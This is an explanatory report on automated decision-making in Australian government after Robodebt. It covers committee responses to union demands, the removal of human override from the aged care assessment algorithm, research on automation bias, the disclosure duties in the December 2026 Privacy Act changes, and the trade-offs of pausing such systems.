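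The public accounts committee, to which the CPSU had given evidence, reported the next month. It called for a whole-of-government framework for AI use, according to the Department of the House of Representatives' *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025). The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* shows that the committee also proposed new questions for the annual census of APS employees. These would cover which technologies staff use, "from automated decision-making through to generative AI", how the systems affect specific decisions, and what training staff have had. The answers would fill a gap in the CPSU's own survey, which covered only AI, but they would not show the public which system had decided a particular person's claim.

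The Joint Select Committee on AI had the least time. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that the House appointed it on 20 August 2026. By 24 November, less than four weeks after the CPSU appeared before it, the committee had tabled more than 40 recommendations. It had heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before AI tools go live, and work with unions and industry so that workers share in the gains. It also supported an AI Safety Regulator, which Albanese had foreshadowed on 10 November, and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

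| Union demand | Closest committee recommendation | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory framework for government ADM | Put 17.1 and 17.2 into effect (Senate, 2024) | Taken up |
| An official makes every final decision | Ban final decisions at work without any human oversight (House, 2025) | Partly met, for workers only |
| Knowledge of where agencies use these systems | Ask APS staff in the annual census (public accounts, 2025) | Partly met |
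| Consultation before new technology arrives | Encourage earlier consultation (Joint Select, 2026) | Partly met, with no duty on employers |
| A national AI authority and binding rules | Create an AI Safety Regulator (Joint Select, 2026) | Partly met |
| A pause on complex ADM | None reported | Apparently left out |

The last row is the least certain. Dynamic Business's account of the Joint Select Committee's report doesn't mention a pause or having a human make the final decision, but it was written for small businesses, which have little interest in how Centrelink decides claims, so it may have left these out. The first three inquiries could not have answered the union's call for a pause because they finished well before the union made it.

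Both the proposed regulator and the authority the ACTU wants would need a remit beyond AI to cover another scheme like Robodebt. None of the Joint Select Committee's recommendations is law, and the government has not yet decided which to adopt.

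## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

Unions, ministers and independent MPs all cite Robodebt in their arguments. They disagree about what caused the harm, whether human involvement prevents such harm, and whether agencies disclose so little that complex automated decision-making should stop until binding rules exist.

### Did automation cause the harm?

Holmes called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, but the fuller passage in IDM also lists careless design, missing design standards, suppressed concerns and disregard for the consequences as causes. Automation was one cause among several, and the dispute is about how much of the harm it caused.

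Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives automation less weight. Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making at all, since the Department of Human Services mostly took an existing data match and removed the human investigation that used to follow. He traces the scheme to public servants trying to meet savings targets, and says a politicised public service then defended it stubbornly. The Royal Commission described the setting in similar terms, referring in extracts published by Self Employed Australia to a "powerful drive for savings" and intense pressure on officials, including senior ones. If Carney is right, rules about software would not remove those pressures.

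The legal fault also came before the software, since government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging contradicted social security policy going back to the 1980s.

Before the online system, staff handled Robodebt cases manually. In November 2019 the Federal Court found Deanna Amato's debt unlawful for lack of evidence. The same reasoning applies when staff do the calculation, so debts from the manual phase were also invalid wherever officials relied solely on averaged tax data. Not all averaging before Robodebt had this defect. Officers used it only in limited circumstances, and recipients often agreed that the result matched their real income, which provided evidence that the automated process did not collect.

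Governments have applied unlawful blanket rules to welfare claims without computers too. In 1977 the High Court ruled against the Commonwealth for refusing unemployment payments during the summer school holidays. Carney notes that this challenge took only months, far less time than the campaign against Robodebt.

Automation clearly increased the number of people exposed to the error. The number of notices the online system sent in a week soon matched the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year. The extra files were also weaker cases. According to the Royal Commission, staff had probably already found most of the overpayments for those years in the files they had reviewed. Investigating the remaining discrepancies by hand would have cost a lot and recovered little, but automation made it cheap to pursue them.

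Automation made errors harder to stop. If a current recipient did not arrange repayments within 28 days of a debt notice, the Department of Human Services automatically began withholding part of their benefit. It also automatically generated most of its garnishee notices, which require a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money. Very few cases reached an outside reviewer. Carney calculates that the tribunal heard about one in 2,000 of the 794,000 debts he counts, or roughly 400.

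Averaging therefore explains why so many individual debts were wrong, and automation explains much of why there were hundreds of thousands of them. To estimate each cause's share better, someone would need to take random samples of files from the manual and online phases and recalculate the debts from payslips. Similar error rates would mean that averaging caused the wrong amounts, while a much higher rate online would show that staff had been catching mistakes. In DHS's own 2014 analysis, almost every averaged debt differed from the manual figure, which suggests that averaging caused most of the errors.

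Robodebt supports only some of the arguments unions might make about AI. The scheme is not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, but it does show how a government can defend a faulty system for years. Carney tests whether that could happen again by imagining two successors. One has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and the other uses machine learning or a large language model. He doubts that, under the laws in force at the time, either would have ended without a change of government, because only the courts stopped Robodebt, and they did so on a point of law. Courts would have fewer grounds to stop a system that was lawful but often wrong.

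The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, can now refer systemic problems to departments, which have three months to report what they have done. The tribunal made its first referral in December 2024, over how Centrelink had allocated people's earnings to fortnights. The Administrative Review Council received the referral but declined to hold an inquiry. Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate remedies for individuals but do much less about errors that affect everyone a system deals with.

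### Does a human decision or review protect people?

Aged care is a current test case. Since 1 November 2025, the federal Support at Home program, which pays for care in older people's homes, has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much funding each person gets. An assessor interviews the person at home and enters information about their mobility, cognition and other needs. The tool contains 11 established tests, and a rules-based algorithm converts the answers into a funding level. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that the scoring is based on experts' estimates of how much support people with particular answers would need.

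According to an internal note released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called "assessment delegates" still decide each person's classification, but must follow criteria, methods or procedures set out in the rules. In practice they cannot substitute their own judgement. This is a serious problem for the CPSU's demand that the final decision always rest with an APS employee, because an agency could comply by having an employee sign whatever the algorithm produced.

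Assessors used to be able to override the algorithm's result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors now was. According to Aged Care Guide, senators also heard that the department had not trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted providers or consumer advocates about removing the override.

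When the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in February whether the changes were "robo aged care", the aged care minister, Sam Rae, replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice" first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae's description is accurate, but Ryan had complained that experienced clinicians could not reject the algorithm's result, and documenting their advice does not let them do so.

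Official findings since then have mostly supported the critics. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors cannot change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. In an interim report, a Senate committee then called for immediate legislation to restore human override. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care.

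It is less clear how often the algorithm gets a case wrong. SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) describes a man the system classed as low priority before he died, but one case cannot establish a rate. Open Forum points out that every test in the tool has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each of the 11 tests had an independent 5 per cent chance of error, at least one would be wrong in about 43 per cent of assessments. Many of these errors would be too small to change the funding level, and some would cancel out. No study has measured how well the tool predicts the services people go on to need.

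Review outcomes suggest that some assessments were wrong. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, so 59 per cent of the cases decided on their merits led to a change. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People who pursue a review to a decision probably have stronger cases than those who never ask for one, so the error rate across all assessments is likely to be lower than 59 per cent.

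Despite these figures, reviewers may be unable to overrule the algorithm. Under Australian law, a tribunal reviewing a decision has the same powers as the original decision-maker, so it would probably have to apply the same prescribed method. It could correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility, but perhaps not change the weight the algorithm gives to mobility. That would explain why the government is creating a separate review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, has instead introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the algorithm.

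Aged care assessors disagree with a system and cannot act on their disagreement. Research on automation bias looks at the opposite risk, that officials who are free to disagree will go along with the computer. The evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and that a nominal human check can make a bad system look acceptable.

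The two findings are compatible, because someone who trusts a computer no more than an expert may still miss errors made by either. Experiments also lack the workload and savings targets of a real agency. Robodebt had those, and DHS kept averaging income in more than half of its debt calculations after it added a manual check in 2017.

Canada requires more human involvement as the stakes rise. Under its 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal agencies complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels may decide alone, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Unlike the CPSU's rule, which applies to every case, this saves officials' time for decisions that could do lasting damage. But it depends on agencies rating their own systems honestly, and DHS would have had a strong incentive to rate a debt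 letter as minor and reversible. Human sign-off would also be as meaningless in Canada as in Australian aged care if the person signing had no power to change the decision.

According to The Medical Republic, Chaney told Parliament that the government is also introducing automated tools in the NDIS to determine first who is eligible and then how much support they receive. One of the tools is called I-CAN. Critics quoted in Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* fear "robo-planning". The aged care experience suggests asking, before the tools start, whether the rules will let officials override the results, and on what grounds.

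Researchers could answer much of this with a trial. Experienced assessors could classify a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, and researchers could then track whose classifications better matched the care people needed. A second group of assessors would see the algorithm's results and could change them. If they corrected most of the errors, the case for an override would be strong, but if they mostly accepted wrong results, giving a human the final decision would add cost and delay for little protection.

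### Is disclosure poor enough to justify a pause?

The CPSU says nobody knows how widely agencies use these systems. The best evidence comes from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, OAIC staff searched the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025 to see whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency used automated decision-making. Parliament had authorised all 23 to use it, under 64 statutes.

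| What the OAIC found | Agencies (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Disclosed that they used ADM | 4 |
| Mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it | 9 |
| Did not mention ADM | 10 |
| Had published guidelines or a policy on ADM | 0 |

The four agencies that disclosed their use of automated decision-making (ADM) were the tax office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department. None explained clearly how it used ADM. One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but this gave readers no information about the automated system that calculated fees on its online portal. The government could have given the same assurance while running Robodebt, which used no AI.

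The results are weaker evidence of concealment than they look, because the OAIC did not ask any agency whether it used ADM, and an agency with legal authority to use it may never have done so. Using outside sources, the OAIC judged that two more agencies probably used ADM, although its detailed results record such evidence for three. If those were the only other users, more than half of the agencies using ADM had disclosed it, but if all 23 used it, 17 per cent had. The review also did not assess whether any system made accurate decisions, and it left out agencies that have no specific law on ADM but use software to guide officials.

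Openness also does not guarantee good results. The health department was among the four best performers on openness, yet it runs the aged care tool that the Ombudsman criticised.

Agencies arguably already had a duty to disclose their use of ADM. Freedom of information law requires them to publish the information they use to make decisions affecting the public, and the OAIC considers that this includes their use of ADM. The Attorney-General's Department is more cautious, saying the law "may require disclosure". The OAIC's guidelines did not mention ADM at the time of the review, and the OAIC is now amending them.

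A clearer duty begins on 10 December 2026, when changes to the Privacy Act take effect. They apply to federal agencies, to businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million and to some others. An organisation must update its privacy policy if it meets three conditions, which OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out:

- It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
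- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then state the kinds of personal information the program uses, and which kinds of decisions it makes alone or helps people make. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the broad definition can cover a spreadsheet with automated formulas and apply even when a person makes the final decision. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* says the duty covers decisions made from 10 December, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

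The change gives people no right to contest a decision or request more information, and organisations do not have to notify them individually. It also omits the right to ask how a decision was made, which the government promised in its Robodebt response. Western Australia's privacy law goes further. Since July 2026, the organisations it covers have had to tell people about significant automated decisions, explain the process on request and let them ask for human intervention.

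A privacy policy under the new federal duty would have revealed that DHS used tax data to raise debts automatically, but it would not have had to mention averaging, because organisations do not generally need to disclose exactly how an algorithm works. Carney makes the same criticism, and adds that details in Cabinet documents would remain exempt from freedom of information requests.

Disclosure is therefore poor, and will improve only partly this month. Whether that justifies a pause depends on what the pause would stop. Carney describes two narrow pauses the government has already imposed. Officials suspended the recovery of some overpayments after a 2024 tribunal ruling on how Centrelink had allocated earnings to fortnights. After a long delay, the employment department paused automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments once it realised that the system did not match the law. Both pauses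 left money with people who might otherwise have wrongly lost it, but also delayed some valid debts and penalties.

Stopping a system that grants payments would make claimants wait longer for money. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 claims a week and its staff can decide only 3,000 without the system. After ten weeks, 20,000 people would be waiting, many of them with little to live on. The CPSU's definition of complex ADM covers systems that determine access to support as well as those that cut it, so a pause could cause such delays unless the government hired more staff or exempted simple approvals. There appears to be no published estimate of the delay. A pause might do less harm in aged care, since assessors already visit each person and could resume making the judgement themselves, and the existing system already causes delays.

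Waiting also makes systems harder to stop, because agencies come to depend on them. When British courts found problems with how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treated people whose pay dates shifted, the government refused to redesign the whole scheme. Carney reports that the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would be too expensive.

The OAIC's review is not detailed enough to show which Australian systems should stop. To show that, each agency would need to list the systems it uses, the decisions each one affects, how often reviewers overturn those decisions, and how long people would wait if staff took over. A pause would be easiest to defend for systems that take away money or support and whose results no official can change. The list might also show that pausing a system that accurately approves simple claims would do more harm than good.
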